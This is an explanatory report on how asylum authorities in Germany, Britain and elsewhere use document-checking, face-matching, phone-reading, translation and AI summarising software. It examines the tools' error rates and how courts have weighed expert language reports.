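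The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) repeated its test of automated document validation in 2025 with seven systems, using cards from Maryland and California and forgeries supplied with the help of a government forensic laboratory. Five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine cards. The trade news site Biometric Update covered the results under the headline *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Two vendors, Microblink and Incode, published their results, as the site reported in *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

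The table gives their error rates and those of a third, unnamed system. It also converts them into likelihood ratios, which here compare how probable a result is for a forged and for a genuine card:

| System | Forged cards accepted | Genuine cards rejected | How much likelier a rejection is if the card is forged | How much likelier an acceptance is if the card is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% | about 31 times | about 110 times |
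| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% | about 144 times | about 7 times |
| Unnamed (number 4) | more than 10% | more than 97% | less than 1 | less than 1 |

Biometric Update called Microblink's system the clear best performer, which makes sense for a buyer who mainly wants to keep fraud out. But a rejection by Incode's system is stronger evidence of forgery, because that system rarely rejects a genuine card. An asylum office should prefer Incode's error rates if it wants to use a rejection as evidence against someone, and Microblink's if it wants to confirm that a document is genuine. The third system rejected nearly everything, and both of its ratios are below 1, so an official would have done better to believe the opposite of each result.

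All these figures come from modern plastic cards issued by two states, in formats that vendors can study in advance. An office that sees passports, military booklets and family registers from a hundred countries can't expect the same error rates. The trials do show that a tool on the market may be useless, and that a buyer would not learn this from a sales brochure.

### How many forgeries does BAMF find?

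German figures vary greatly with the documents examined:

- In 2015, BAMF examined 6,822 Syrian documents and objected to 8 percent, according to a government answer on the website kleineAnfragen.
- From January to September 2016, fluter reported, BAMF's forensic examiners received about 75,000 suspect documents and presumed about 7,000 of them to be forgeries, roughly 9 percent.
- By July 2018, local immigration authorities had sent 33,213 identity documents to BAMF for a later check. A memo by the Linksfraktion, the Left party's group in parliament, puts the forgeries at 211, or 0.6 percent, with 219 documents still under examination.

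None of these figures is an error rate. BAMF doesn't know how many forgeries its examiners missed, or how many of their objections were wrong. But the figures can serve as rough estimates of how common forgeries are among the documents a machine would check. If the two American systems had the same error rates on German files and 8 percent of documents were forged, about 73 percent of the documents that Microblink's system rejects would be forgeries, and about 93 percent of those that Incode's rejects. If only 0.6 percent were forged, the shares would fall to about 17 and 48 percent, so most documents that either system rejects would be genuine.

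In 2018, the government could not say whether the 211 forgeries accompanied false statements about identity. In another 11,187 completed reviews of earlier decisions, it found no case in which false information about origin or identity justified withdrawing protection.

### Why a forged passport may fit a true claim

The man in the EUAA's example bought a false passport although he had told the truth about his nationality. Others may buy one to board a plane. If a forged passport shows the holder's real name and nationality, finding that it is forged only removes one piece of support for their story.

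Suppose 10 percent of truthful applicants from a country hand in a forged document, and 20 percent of those with false claims do. Even a certain finding of forgery then has a likelihood ratio of only 2. It raises a 5 percent probability that the claim is false to about 10 percent, and a 30 percent probability to about 46 percent. The real percentages are unknown, but the example shows why a perfect forgery detector would still be a weak detector of false claims.

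Missing identity papers are also a poor sign that an asylum claim is weak. In 2025, BAMF granted some form of protection to 44.3 percent of applicants without them, excluding cases it closed on formal grounds. *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das erste Halbjahr 2026* (Bünger, Achelwilm and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the Left party, compares this with 37.5 percent for all applicants. Differences between nationalities may explain the gap, since people from some dangerous countries seldom have papers.

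In Britain, section 8 of a 2004 statute requires officials to count it against an applicant's credibility if the applicant presents an invalid passport as though it were valid. The Court of Appeal later interpreted this to mean that such behaviour is potentially damaging, so the tribunal decides how much it matters in each case.

For documents in general, British judges follow *Tanveer Ahmed*, a 2002 decision of the Immigration Appeal Tribunal. The claimant must show that a document is reliable, and the judge decides whether it is after considering all the evidence together. The Home Office has to prove forgery only if it alleges forgery. The tribunal recognised that a genuine form can contain false statements, so establishing whether a document is forged often doesn't settle whether it is reliable.

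This approach protects claimants from having a whole case dismissed because of one bad document. But it also lets a caseworker write that software found "anomalies" and give the paper little weight, without alleging a forgery that the Home Office would have to prove. If forgeries are rare, most documents flagged by a tool like Microblink's would be genuine. The caseworker should at least have to name the feature the software flagged and give the tool's error rate for that type of document.

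Officials sometimes have a duty to check a document before dismissing it. In *Singh and Others v Belgium* (2012), a family said they were Sikhs from Afghanistan, but Belgian officials did not believe they were Afghan. On appeal, the family produced emails with attached documents indicating that the UN refugee agency in New Delhi had registered them as refugees. The appeal board gave the papers no weight because such copies were easy to forge and the family had not supplied originals. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to an effective remedy, because the papers were central to the claim and Belgium could have checked them by asking the agency.

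In *QC (China)* (2021), Britain's Upper Tribunal held that officials have a duty to verify a document only exceptionally, when it is central to the claim and they can easily authenticate it. In those cases, asking the issuing body provides better evidence than any forgery detector, provided the inquiry doesn't alert the state that the applicant fears.

### Does the document belong to this person?

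Software compares a person with the photograph in their document by turning each face into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the two lists are. It counts a similarity above a set cut-off as a match. It can wrongly match two different people or wrongly reject the document's true owner.

The first DHS trial tested how well software matches a selfie to the photograph on an identity card. The 1,633 paid volunteers took a selfie and a picture of their card. The testers set the cut-off so that one in 10,000 pairs of different people would wrongly match. At that setting, nine of the 16 systems wrongly rejected fewer than 1 percent of true owners, while the worst failed to match anyone. Of all errors, 55 percent occurred while the software was extracting the photograph from the picture of the card. A passport chip avoids this problem because it supplies the original image file.

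The 2025 trial again tested 16 systems, of which 10 met the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The volunteers used only three phone models, all from large manufacturers, as Mobile ID World reported in *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

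An authority that accepts selfies from home must also check that the face is live and not a photograph or a mask. In the first trial, programs that require the user to perform an action, such as turning the head, failed for 9 percent of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent of those over 45. Offices that photograph applicants in person, as BAMF does, avoid this source of error.

Good results also depend on the algorithm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continuously tests face software on government photographs. With good-quality photographs, the leading algorithms in these tests fail to match two pictures of the same person less than 1 percent of the time, even with a cut-off at which only one in a million pairs of different people match. That is far better than any published result for dialect recognition. But some commercial products are much worse. *A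 large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested five products on 3,991 people. One wrongly rejected about one genuine user in ten, and two others had clearly different error rates for at least one demographic group.

### Searching a database for a face

In a one-to-one comparison, the software has only one chance to confuse the applicant with someone else. A search compares one photograph with every photograph in a database, and each comparison could produce a false match. If f is the false match rate for a single pair and N is the number of other people in the database, the expected number of false matches is N × f. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

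| People in the database | Expected false matches if f is 1 in 10,000 | Expected false matches if f is 1 in a million | Probability of at least one if f is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% |

Suppose an office searches a database of a million people for each of 1,000 new applicants, ten of whom registered earlier under another name. With a false match rate of one in a million, the search may find all ten, but it will also return a stranger for about 626 of the other 990. Fewer than two in every 100 flagged applicants would actually have registered before. With a rate of one in a billion, the search would wrongly flag about one applicant. To limit false matches, an office therefore has to use a stricter cut-off as its database grows, and it will miss more real matches as a result.

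The German government told the Bundestag that BAMF's system, LiBiAs, compares all new photographs every day with those already in the office's case files. BAMF also has every applicant's fingerprints, so it can check a face match against independent evidence before anyone confronts the applicant with it. Without such a check, a face match is only a reason to look further. A Canadian federal judge set aside a decision that had relied on a face match to strip two women of refugee status.

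Face recognition algorithms produce more false matches for some groups than for others. A 2019 NIST study by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. For many algorithms, false match rates were highest among people from East Asia, West Africa and East Africa and lowest among Eastern Europeans, and the rates differed by up to a factor of 100. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, so the training pictures probably explain part of the gap. Women, children and old people also had more false matches. Rates of missed matches differed much less between groups. Algorithms have improved since, and the study found some search software with hardly any difference between groups, so an office should ask for error rates by group for the exact version it buys.

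Even if face matching worked equally well for every demographic group, it would still confuse people within a group more often than people chosen at random. In the first DHS trial, impostors from the same demographic group as the person they impersonated succeeded ten times as often as random impostors. A search of an asylum database compares a young Afghan man with many other young Afghan men, so an error rate measured on random pairs of people will understate how often the search confuses him with someone else.

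### Searching the internet for a face

Germany wants to search much more widely, and section 15b of its Asylum Act lets BAMF compare an applicant's photograph with publicly accessible material online. According to the Bundestag's *Nutzung biometrischer Datenbanken durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2025), BAMF may do this only if the applicant has no valid passport, the search is necessary to establish identity or nationality, and no less intrusive method is available.

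Members of the Left party objected that such a search requires a database of faces scraped from the internet, and the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that build such databases by untargeted scraping. The government disagreed in July 2025 but gave no detailed reasoning. At the time, BAMF was still planning how to implement the section. The objection is technically strong, because a program can't compare a face with millions of web pages in reasonable time unless someone has indexed them first.

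The risk of a false match is also highest in these searches because they cover so many faces. Among a billion faces, even a false match rate of one in a billion produces an average of one false match per search. A correct match can mislead too. If the search correctly found Farid in a school photograph from Mashhad, the match would fit his account of his childhood, but an official who had not read that account carefully might take it as proof that he is Iranian.

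In June 2026 the interior ministry proposed a wider power. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) would let officials automatically compare personal data in the asylum file with public internet data when they reasonably doubt a statement that matters to the decision. An official would have to assess every result by hand, and the office would have to document the comparison and delete the collected data once it no longer needs them. But if the office deletes its copy of a matching web page before an appeal, the applicant can't show the judge that the page concerns someone else.

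The draft requires an evaluation at least every five years. The listed criteria include faster procedures and data protection, but not how often a match is wrong. Another clause would let authorities use applicants' data to train and test their software. That would remove a legal obstacle to measuring error rates, but it wouldn't require anyone to measure them.

### Estimating age from a face

Applicants under 18 receive extra protection, but many young applicants have no birth certificate to prove their age. In Britain, border officials first judge age by appearance and demeanour, and treat a person as an adult only if these very strongly suggest that the person is significantly over 18. In July 2025 Angela Eagle, then a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the department would test software that estimates age from a photograph and might bring it into full use during 2026 if the tests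 went well.

In 2024, NIST published a test of software that estimates age from faces, run on about 11.5 million photographs from US government files. On a common set of visa photographs, the best algorithm was off by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best in 2014. Error rates were almost always higher for women and girls.

An average error of three years is good for many purposes but large for someone near 18. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the software would place about 45 percent of people aged 17 and a half at 18 or over. If officials counted only estimates of 25 or more as evidence of adulthood, they would wrongly flag about 3 percent of these teenagers as adults. But they would get no evidence of adulthood for about 90 percent of 20-year-olds, so the software would mostly pick out people whose age was already fairly obvious.

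Errors in facial age estimates may be larger in practice than in tests on visa photographs. Visa applicants pose for a decent photograph, while a teenager who has just crossed the sea may look older from sun, hunger and lack of sleep. A useful trial would therefore test the software on photographs of recent arrivals whose birth dates are later confirmed by reliable documents.

The software could help most when an official has mistaken a child for an adult and the software estimates an age below 18. On the same assumptions, such an estimate is about 15 times as likely for someone aged 17 and a half as for someone aged 25. It would be a good reason to send the person to social workers for a full assessment, which costs the state little if the estimate is wrong.

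## What other machine-made reports enter the file, and were they tested?

American government laboratories have tested face and document software on large numbers of people and cards. Asylum files also contain machine-made reports on names, phones and interviews, but the authorities have published much less about these. Most of those figures measure how often a program gave a usable result or agreed with the applicant, not how often it was wrong.

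### Names

Arabic writing usually leaves out short vowels, and Arabic-speaking countries spell names differently in Latin letters. A man called Gamal in Egypt would usually be Jamal in Syria and might be Djamel in Algeria. BAMF's name software uses such differences to estimate a person's country of origin. The method is a trade secret, so outsiders can't check which lists of names it uses, how old they are, or how much more common a spelling must be elsewhere before it counts against the applicant.

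Even with a perfect list, many people's names would be weak evidence of where they come from. Ahmad is a common name from Morocco to Iraq. A family that moved from Iraq to Syria two generations ago may have kept its Iraqi spelling. In other cases, a clerk or interpreter may have chosen the spelling. Suppose a spelling is three times as common among Iraqis as among Syrians. If 5 percent of the people who say they are Syrian are Iraqi, that spelling raises the probability that one of them is Iraqi to only about 14 percent.

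In early 2023, the name results supported 24 percent of applicants, did not support 27 percent and were inconclusive for 49 percent. DIAS supported 81 percent in the same period. The worked example for DIAS put the share of false claims at about 7 percent. If that also held for the people whose names BAMF checked, at least 20 of the 27 percentage points would come from truthful applicants, even if the software caught every false claim. The software would then contradict more than one truthful applicant in five, and its likelihood ratio could not exceed 5.

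The 7 percent figure is uncertain, and BAMF does not run both tools on exactly the same people. But the share of false claims would have to be several times higher for most of the name contradictions to be correct.

### Phones

BAMF has been reading applicants' phones since 2017. Mahmoud, a Syrian social worker whom Mrkaja interviewed, applied for asylum in 2019. An official plugged his phone into a cable and gave it back about half an hour later. He was told the office only wanted to check that he had been in Jordan. He had already handed in his passport with a visa and his Syrian identity card, so the law did not allow BAMF to read the phone.

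Jentsch Rechtsanwälte (2025), a Berlin law firm acting for an applicant who complained to the data protection commissioner, describes the steps:

1. BAMF copies everything on the phone.
2. Software called MSAB Kiosk turns the copy into a report on signs of origin. BAMF puts the report in a digital vault, and at this stage nobody has read it.
3. If the official handling the claim asks for the report, a BAMF employee with full legal training reads it and decides whether to release it.
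4. The official can then question the applicant about the report and use it in the decision.

In the first half of 2023, 73.2 percent of these evaluations gave no usable result. Over the years, they contradicted the applicant's account in only 2 to 3 percent of cases. If that also held in early 2023, roughly a quarter of the evaluations supported the applicant's account. By January 2025 the program had cost €22 million.

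The 2 to 3 percent may include false alarms. The law firm lists several ways a report can go wrong. A map of locations can include places where someone else took a photograph and sent it to the applicant. If a school friend in Mashhad sends Farid holiday pictures, the map may show him in Iran when he was in Herat. Location tags are also often inaccurate. The software has trouble identifying Arabic dialects, particularly when people type Arabic in Latin letters. On some phones it can read only part of the data, which distorts the totals.

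Someone who wants to deceive BAMF can buy another phone or delete data before registering, so mistakes in the reports are likely to affect mainly people who did not think to prepare their phones.

BAMF argues that the reports also help people who have no papers, because phone data may confirm what they say. About nine in ten usable reports supported the applicant, which fits this defence better than the aim of catching fraud. But a phone prepared in advance will also support a false claim, so officials need to know how hard the supporting data would have been to fake. For example, two years of calls to relatives in Aleppo are better evidence than a Syrian number saved last week.

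### The 2023 judgment and what followed

Three applicants sued over the practice in 2021 with the help of Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation. The administrative court in Berlin ruled for one of them that June. The case then went straight to the Federal Administrative Court, which decided it on 16 February 2023.

The law at the time let BAMF evaluate a phone only if milder means could not establish the person's identity or nationality. BAMF copied phones at registration, before it had interviewed the person. The court held that copying a phone is part of evaluating it and is itself a serious intrusion, so BAMF had to consider milder means before copying. The court did not decide whether the practice also broke EU data protection law, and its ruling did not depend on how accurate the reports are.

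Lawmakers responded by amending section 15a of the Asylum Act, which since 27 February 2024 has treated copying and evaluating as separate steps. BAMF may copy a phone if it needs to establish identity or nationality because the applicant has no valid passport or other suitable proof. Only the evaluation still requires that milder means have failed. The government stated in its explanation of the bill that early copying would remain possible.

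Sarah Lincoln of Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte told Mrkaja that BAMF now stores phone data in reserve and evaluates it when other methods fail. She considers this a way around the judgment. The federal data protection commissioner's office also said that blanket copying of phones, without asking whether it is proportionate, is unlawful.

If BAMF follows the new order of steps, a misleading phone report is less likely to shape the first interview. But the official now opens the report when everything else was unclear, and may be tempted to give a weak sign too much weight.

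The data protection proceedings began with a complaint in February 2021. By June 2025, the commissioner had written to both sides and proposed a formal warning to BAMF. In her provisional view, BAMF had acted unlawfully in this case because milder means were available, but she did not accept that section 15a itself breaks EU law. The applicant's lawyers welcomed the warning and asked for a ban on the whole practice.

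EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and the lawyers argue that neither BAMF nor a court can properly check whether a phone report is accurate. They add that a BAMF employee, who has to follow the office's instructions, cannot replace a judge. They also name questioning and speech samples as milder alternatives to reading phones, so a ban on reading phones could lead BAMF to rely more on DIAS.

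### What should an official make of an empty report?

Suppose BAMF reads 1,000 phones and 732 give no usable result. If 50 of the owners are making false claims and all 50 have wiped their phones, they account for 50 of the 732 empty reports, or 7 percent, compared with 5 percent of the whole group. If 300 owners are making false claims and all have wiped their phones, they account for 41 percent of the empty reports, compared with 30 percent of the group. In practice some people with false claims will have usable phones, so the difference will be smaller.

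The weight of an inconclusive result depends on how often truthful and untruthful people get one. If the two rates are about equal, the result should change nothing. An inconclusive result would mean more from a check that seldom fails than from phone reports, which fail for most people, or the name software, which fails for half. For example, if only one genuine passport in a hundred had an unreadable chip but half of the forged ones did, an unreadable chip would have a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of forgery.

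Officials can still record the result in a misleading way. "The phone data did not confirm the claimed origin" is accurate for an empty report, but a judge may read it as a point against the applicant. An empty report does not contradict the applicant, so it can't justify denying them the benefit of the doubt. The name software at least has a category for unclear results, which the two tick boxes for DIAS lack.

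### Machine translation

Most interviews are translated before anyone assesses them. BAMF uses human interpreters and described its practice to the local news project Tünews international for *Translation during interviews* (2026). Applicants state their preferred language when BAMF opens the file, and the office provides an interpreter for a particular dialect if it knows the applicant speaks one. If problems arise, the official may interrupt the interview and bring in another interpreter, or invite the applicant back. The official can do this only if someone in the room notices the problem.

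Software can do part of this work, such as translating letters and phone messages that an applicant hands in. Applicants can use it too, and a tribunal has already had to deal with a ChatGPT translation. An office would need to know how often the software changes the meaning of what applicants say in Dari, Pashto, Kurmanji or Tigrinya, including the words people use in asylum interviews. Neither BAMF's answer nor the British evaluation of AI tools described below contains this figure.

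Standard scores for translation software are a poor substitute. BLEU, a common one, counts how many words and short runs of words in the program's version also appear in a human translation. If the human version is "They did not threaten my brother" and the program writes "They did threaten my brother", all five of the program's words match, and so do three of its four word pairs, although the meaning is reversed.

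Small error rates also add up over a long interview. If the software changed the meaning of one answer in a hundred and the applicant gave 150 answers, the chance of at least one such error would be about 78 percent, assuming the errors are independent. At one in a thousand, it would still be about 14 percent.

Some translation errors can make an applicant seem to be lying. Persian and Dari use the same word for "he" and "she", so a program must guess from the context. If it guesses wrong, a sister-in-law who warned Farid may appear as a man in one answer and a woman in the next. Afghans also use a solar calendar whose year starts in March. If Farid says that men came to the house in the winter of 1400, he means between December 2021 and March 2022. A program that converts only the year may write 2021, and an official who finds January 2022 in another document will see a contradiction. Human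 interpreters make such mistakes too, but they can ask the applicant when they are unsure.

### Summaries of British interviews

The Home Office has used a program to summarise interview transcripts since April 2026. The program runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants both of the department's AI tools suspended. It condenses a transcript of perhaps 50 pages into a short text for the caseworker.

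The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on a pilot in two decision-making units in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the program in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each time a comparison group of 15 worked without it. The participants logged 334 cases with the program and 95 without. Those who had a summary got through the transcript in about 49 minutes instead of 72, or 32 percent less time. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found their quality similar in both groups.

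Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did, judged 9 percent to be inaccurate or incomplete, and removed those from the pilot. The quality comparison therefore covers only cases whose summaries had passed a check, and cannot show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad one. Since April 2026 specialists have checked only a small sample, so bad summaries now reach caseworkers.

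The comparison was also too small to reliably detect a fall in quality of 10 percentage points. The evaluation does not give the sample size, but even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged decisions, chance alone could have produced a difference of about 11 points between the groups.

The caseworkers' opinions were mixed. Of the 26 who answered the survey after the first phase, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23 percent were not fully confident in it. None of the 11 people interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence because people are often unaware of what influenced them.

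### How many summaries fail now?

After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed. The specialists presumably flagged the other 19 as doubtful. Failed and flagged summaries go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. Open Rights Group divides these 30 by the original 203 to get a second failure rate of 15 percent.

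Both rates are higher than the 9 percent in the pilot. If the 203 were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 17 and 28 percent by the first count and between 11 and 20 percent by the second. But the two tests used different criteria. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries for missing information. The later marking form has five criteria, and only two can fail a summary: usefulness for orientation and consistency with the facts. Leaving out the most important facts is one of the other three, so a summary with a serious gap can pass as long as the checker still finds it useful.

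Open Rights Group estimates that the 203 checks covered 0.3 percent of the summaries made between April and July. It divided the checks by about 70,000 cases because the Home Office has not disclosed the number of summaries. The true share may be somewhat larger, because Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that the program became operational on 27 April. Counting three months of cases instead of four would give 0.4 percent.

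Although specialists checked few of the summaries, a random sample of 203 would be enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. The low share matters more for applicants, because more than 99 percent of summaries reach a caseworker without a specialist's check. At a failure rate of 15 to 22 percent, roughly 10,000 to 15,500 of 70,000 summaries would be faulty.

### The Home Office's case for the program

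Norris told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the program to decide a claim and must read all the evidence themselves. Quality checks on decisions cover whether the caseworker considered every document. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a Home Office spokesperson as saying that the department monitors the AI tools regularly and will publish new evaluations. In an April 2026 answer, a minister said that the Cabinet Office had reviewed and agreed the methods of the pilot evaluation.

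The case for summaries has some force, because caseworkers without one often return to a claim weeks after the interview and rely on their notes and memory, which also leave things out. But the main safeguard is that caseworkers read the whole transcript, and the program saves time on that reading. People read faster when they already know the outline, so Illingworth goes too far in arguing that the program saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. But a caseworker who skims the passages that the summary does not mention is likely to miss what it left out.

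The checks on caseworkers are also weak. *An inspection of asylum casework*, a report by Britain's borders inspectorate (ICIBI) on the second half of 2025, found that none of the main decision-making units met the target of 75 percent satisfactory decisions. Inspectors put the rate at 54 percent and the Home Office put it at 62 percent. When senior caseworkers rechecked the specialists' assessments of decisions, they found only 38 percent satisfactory. In a staff survey, 84 percent of respondents believed senior managers put quantity before quality. The pilot measured decision quality with the same internal assessment system, so its finding that the program made no difference depends on assessments that were often found unsatisfactory when rechecked.

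Outsiders have little chance to assess the tools themselves. The Home Office refused a request for information about its evaluation of the pilot tests. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, the information regulator, upheld the refusal because the material concerned the making of government policy and some of it had come to the department in confidence. Open Rights Group reports that the department has no plans for an independent audit. The borders inspectorate told WIRED that it knows of the concerns but would not confirm whether it will inspect the tools next year.

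### Country information and security alerts

A second British program, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in a country by writing a new text, with references, from the Home Office's country policy notes and responses to earlier information requests. All asylum caseworkers have had it since July 2025. Its output is about a country, not the applicant, so it isn't machine evidence in the strict sense, but an error in it could affect many people of the same nationality. If the program leaves out an exception for relatives of former soldiers, for instance, Farid's fear may look unfounded.

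In its pilot, 50 caseworkers used the program and 30 did not. It saved an average of 37 minutes per case, and users judged that it gave enough information and references for 82 percent of their queries. The second figure mainly measures satisfaction, because a caseworker who could already tell whether an answer was complete would hardly need the program. The borders inspectorate later described the effectiveness and reliability of one of the two tools as "varied". In April 2026 Norris said that specialists were still testing Asylum Policy Search. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed by August that testing had ended.

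According to Mrkaja, Germany's migration office, BAMF, uses a system called ASM to search interview transcripts for security matters that could exclude someone from asylum. An official may then report these to the security authorities. The system learns from officials' feedback, and BAMF has spent more than €33 million on it. BAMF does not record how often the system finds a security matter or how often it is wrong, and considers independent monitoring unnecessary. An alert may therefore lead an official to report an applicant, although nobody knows whether most alerts are justified.

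### Why a faulty summary is hard to notice

If DIAS assigns Farid to the wrong country, the official has to put the contradiction to him, and he can explain about Mashhad. Claimants don't get that chance with a summary, though they are the people most likely to spot an omission. Claimants in Britain may correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office does not show them the summary, and Turley confirmed in August 2026 that it doesn't specifically tell them about the use of AI.

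Caseworkers cannot easily spot a faulty summary. In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the program simple. To find out what is missing, a caseworker would have to compare the summary with the whole transcript. Caseworkers can report errors to a special inbox, which received seven reports in the first four months. If there were 10,000 or more faulty summaries, caseworkers reported fewer than one in a thousand.

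Errors in a summary are also harder to measure than errors in dialect recognition. A recording has a dialect, so testers can count right and wrong answers. Tobias Bocklet of TH Nürnberg said in June 2024 that DIAS was right 86 percent of the time and human experts almost 77 percent. Two good summaries of the same interview, however, can differ in nearly every sentence. A tester could have two specialists list the important facts in a transcript before seeing the summary, then count how many the summary includes. That would measure omissions directly, which the Home Office's pass mark doesn't.

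Suppose Farid says in his interview that the Taliban came to the house twice, and that the second time they asked for him by name. The program writes that the Taliban came to the family home looking for his brother, which is true but leaves out the second visit. A caseworker who relies on this summary may conclude that the Taliban have no interest in Farid and refuse his claim. His lawyer could find the second visit in the transcript, but would probably blame the caseworker for overlooking it, since neither the lawyer nor the judge would have seen the summary.

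## How have courts treated language reports and voice matching?

Judges can examine machine evidence only if it is put before them, and dialect scores and interview summaries often aren't. British courts have considered two related kinds of evidence many times. The Home Office relied openly on reports by human language analysts, so claimants could challenge them on appeal. It also used automatic voice matching to accuse tens of thousands of migrants of cheating in English tests. The dispute over those tests began in 2014 and led to the fullest court examination of voice software in migration cases.

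### The 2010 guidance on Sprakab

By 2010 the Home Office had relied on language reports from the Swedish firm Sprakab in many cases. In *RB v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2010), three Upper Tribunal judges used one of those cases to decide how much weight such reports should have. RB had applied for asylum in 2007, saying she was a Bajuni, a member of a small minority, from the Somali island of Koyama. The judges accepted that she should win if this was true. After a half-hour telephone interview, Sprakab had concluded that she spoke the Swahili of the Kenyan coast.

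RB's expert, Margaret Kumbuka, who taught Swahili in London, believed RB. Kumbuka thought that RB had avoided Bajuni words so that Sprakab's Swahili-speaking interviewer would understand her. Sprakab's manager, Pia Fernqvist, explained that the interviewer had used Swahili because 97 percent of people who claimed to be Bajuni turned out to be from Kenya. Kumbuka had not recorded her own interview with RB, and she died shortly before the hearing, so nobody could question her.

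The judges disbelieved RB. They had several reasons besides the Sprakab reports, including her failure to recognise four ordinary Bajuni words in cross-examination. They then gave guidance for future cases:

- Sprakab's reports deserve considerable weight, although they are not infallible.
- If a report is clear, detailed and reasoned, and its conclusion is certain or nearly certain, a judge needs "little more" to decide whether the person's history is true.
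- Each side must give the other the recordings behind any analysis in good time.
- Analysts may stay anonymous if the company discloses their qualifications, unless there is a good reason to name them in a particular case.

The judges trusted Sprakab because several people worked on each report, gave reasons that others could check and drew on a library of recordings. But one of the company's linguists told them that he did not speak Swahili and would repeat any mistake the analyst made, so his approval was not an independent check on what the analyst had heard. Outside researchers could not examine the library. Fernqvist was certain that its labels were right because customers would otherwise be dissatisfied, but the customers were governments, which seldom learn where an applicant really came from.

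Fernqvist also had a "feeling" that about 60 percent of the reports supported the applicant. The Upper Tribunal took this as a sign that Sprakab was not biased towards its clients. But the 60 percent figure is a support rate, like the one the German government publishes for DIAS, and a judge can't tell from it how many of the other 40 percent were right. The 97 percent figure for Bajuni claims has the same weakness if, as seems likely, it came from Sprakab's own reports.

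Sprakab could have produced a better figure from its hiring tests. It tested prospective analysts on a dozen or so recordings from its library, and then on about twenty more that an experienced colleague had already analysed. The scores would at least have shown how often analysts agreed with the company's labels, but the judges did not mention any in their findings.

After the hearing the judges learned of criticism by Derek Nurse, a specialist in Swahili dialects. He had read about 50 Sprakab reports on Bajuni claims and listened to more than 20 interviews. He considered the interviews too short and the conclusions too certain for a language community that war and flight had changed so much. The judges replied that all the reports had gone against the applicant, so he had not seen a fair sample, and that he had no proper basis for calling any of the conclusions wrong. They were right about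 the sample, but their second objection in effect left critics to measure the error rate. Nobody could have shown that a conclusion was wrong without knowing where the person came from, and neither Sprakab nor the Home Office had tested the reports on people whose origin was known.

The Court of Appeal dismissed RB's appeal in 2012. According to the Law Gazette's *Appeal*, it endorsed the guidance with one exception. The tribunal had thought that the rules for expert witnesses need not apply to a report written for an official rather than a court. The appeal judges disagreed because those rules protect the person the report is about. This matters for software too, since an office almost always runs it to help an official rather than to prepare for a trial.

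### What the Supreme Court allowed and required

The problem with the phrase "little more" became clear in the UK Supreme Court's *Secretary of State for Home Department v MN and KY* (2014). MN and KY each said they were born in Mogadishu and belonged to the Benadiri, a minority in Somalia. Sprakab reported "with certainty" that KY's speech came from Kenya and not from Somalia, and it also placed MN's speech in Kenya.

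KY had spoken to Sprakab by telephone for 18 minutes. The main analyst was born in Mogadishu, had a law degree and had last visited Somalia in 1990. The profile attached to the report listed Somali and two of its dialects as the ones this analyst worked on, but not Reer Hamar, the dialect KY said she spoke. The analyst also wrote that KY's knowledge of her home area sounded rehearsed.

The same tribunal judge heard both appeals in late 2010, soon after the guidance came out. He described KY as "caught by that judgment", and in MN's case he called the guidance binding. The Supreme Court held that this was clearly wrong. Such guidance can persuade later judges, but they still have to analyse the report in front of them.

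The court did not reject Sprakab's method. Lord Carnwath, who wrote the judgment, accepted that a tribunal may admit a report in the name of an organisation, even if it doesn't follow the usual form for expert evidence. Analysts may remain anonymous if the tribunal finds good reasons, such as threats against them, and makes sure that the claimant is not disadvantaged. He considered the 2010 findings enough to show acceptable expertise and method unless the evidence in a particular case shows otherwise. But he set conditions:

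- Judges must examine each report critically alongside all the other evidence, and must not limit themselves to the objections the claimant happens to raise.
- The Home Office must show that the analysts have the expertise they claim. It can't just hand over the recording and leave the claimant to find an expert.
- Judges must be able to see what data the analysts used to decide where a dialect is spoken.
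- The claimant's expert must get the recording.
- Analysts may point to a specific mistake about the claimed home if they can show that they know the area, but they must not say whether the claimant sounds convincing. Experts must not act as advocates.

The last condition decided both cases. The Home Office accepted that Sprakab's analysts had shown no expertise in local knowledge, but the earlier judges had relied on the analysts' comments on it. KY won outright because the Home Office had no other grounds for refusing her. MN's case went back to the tribunal.

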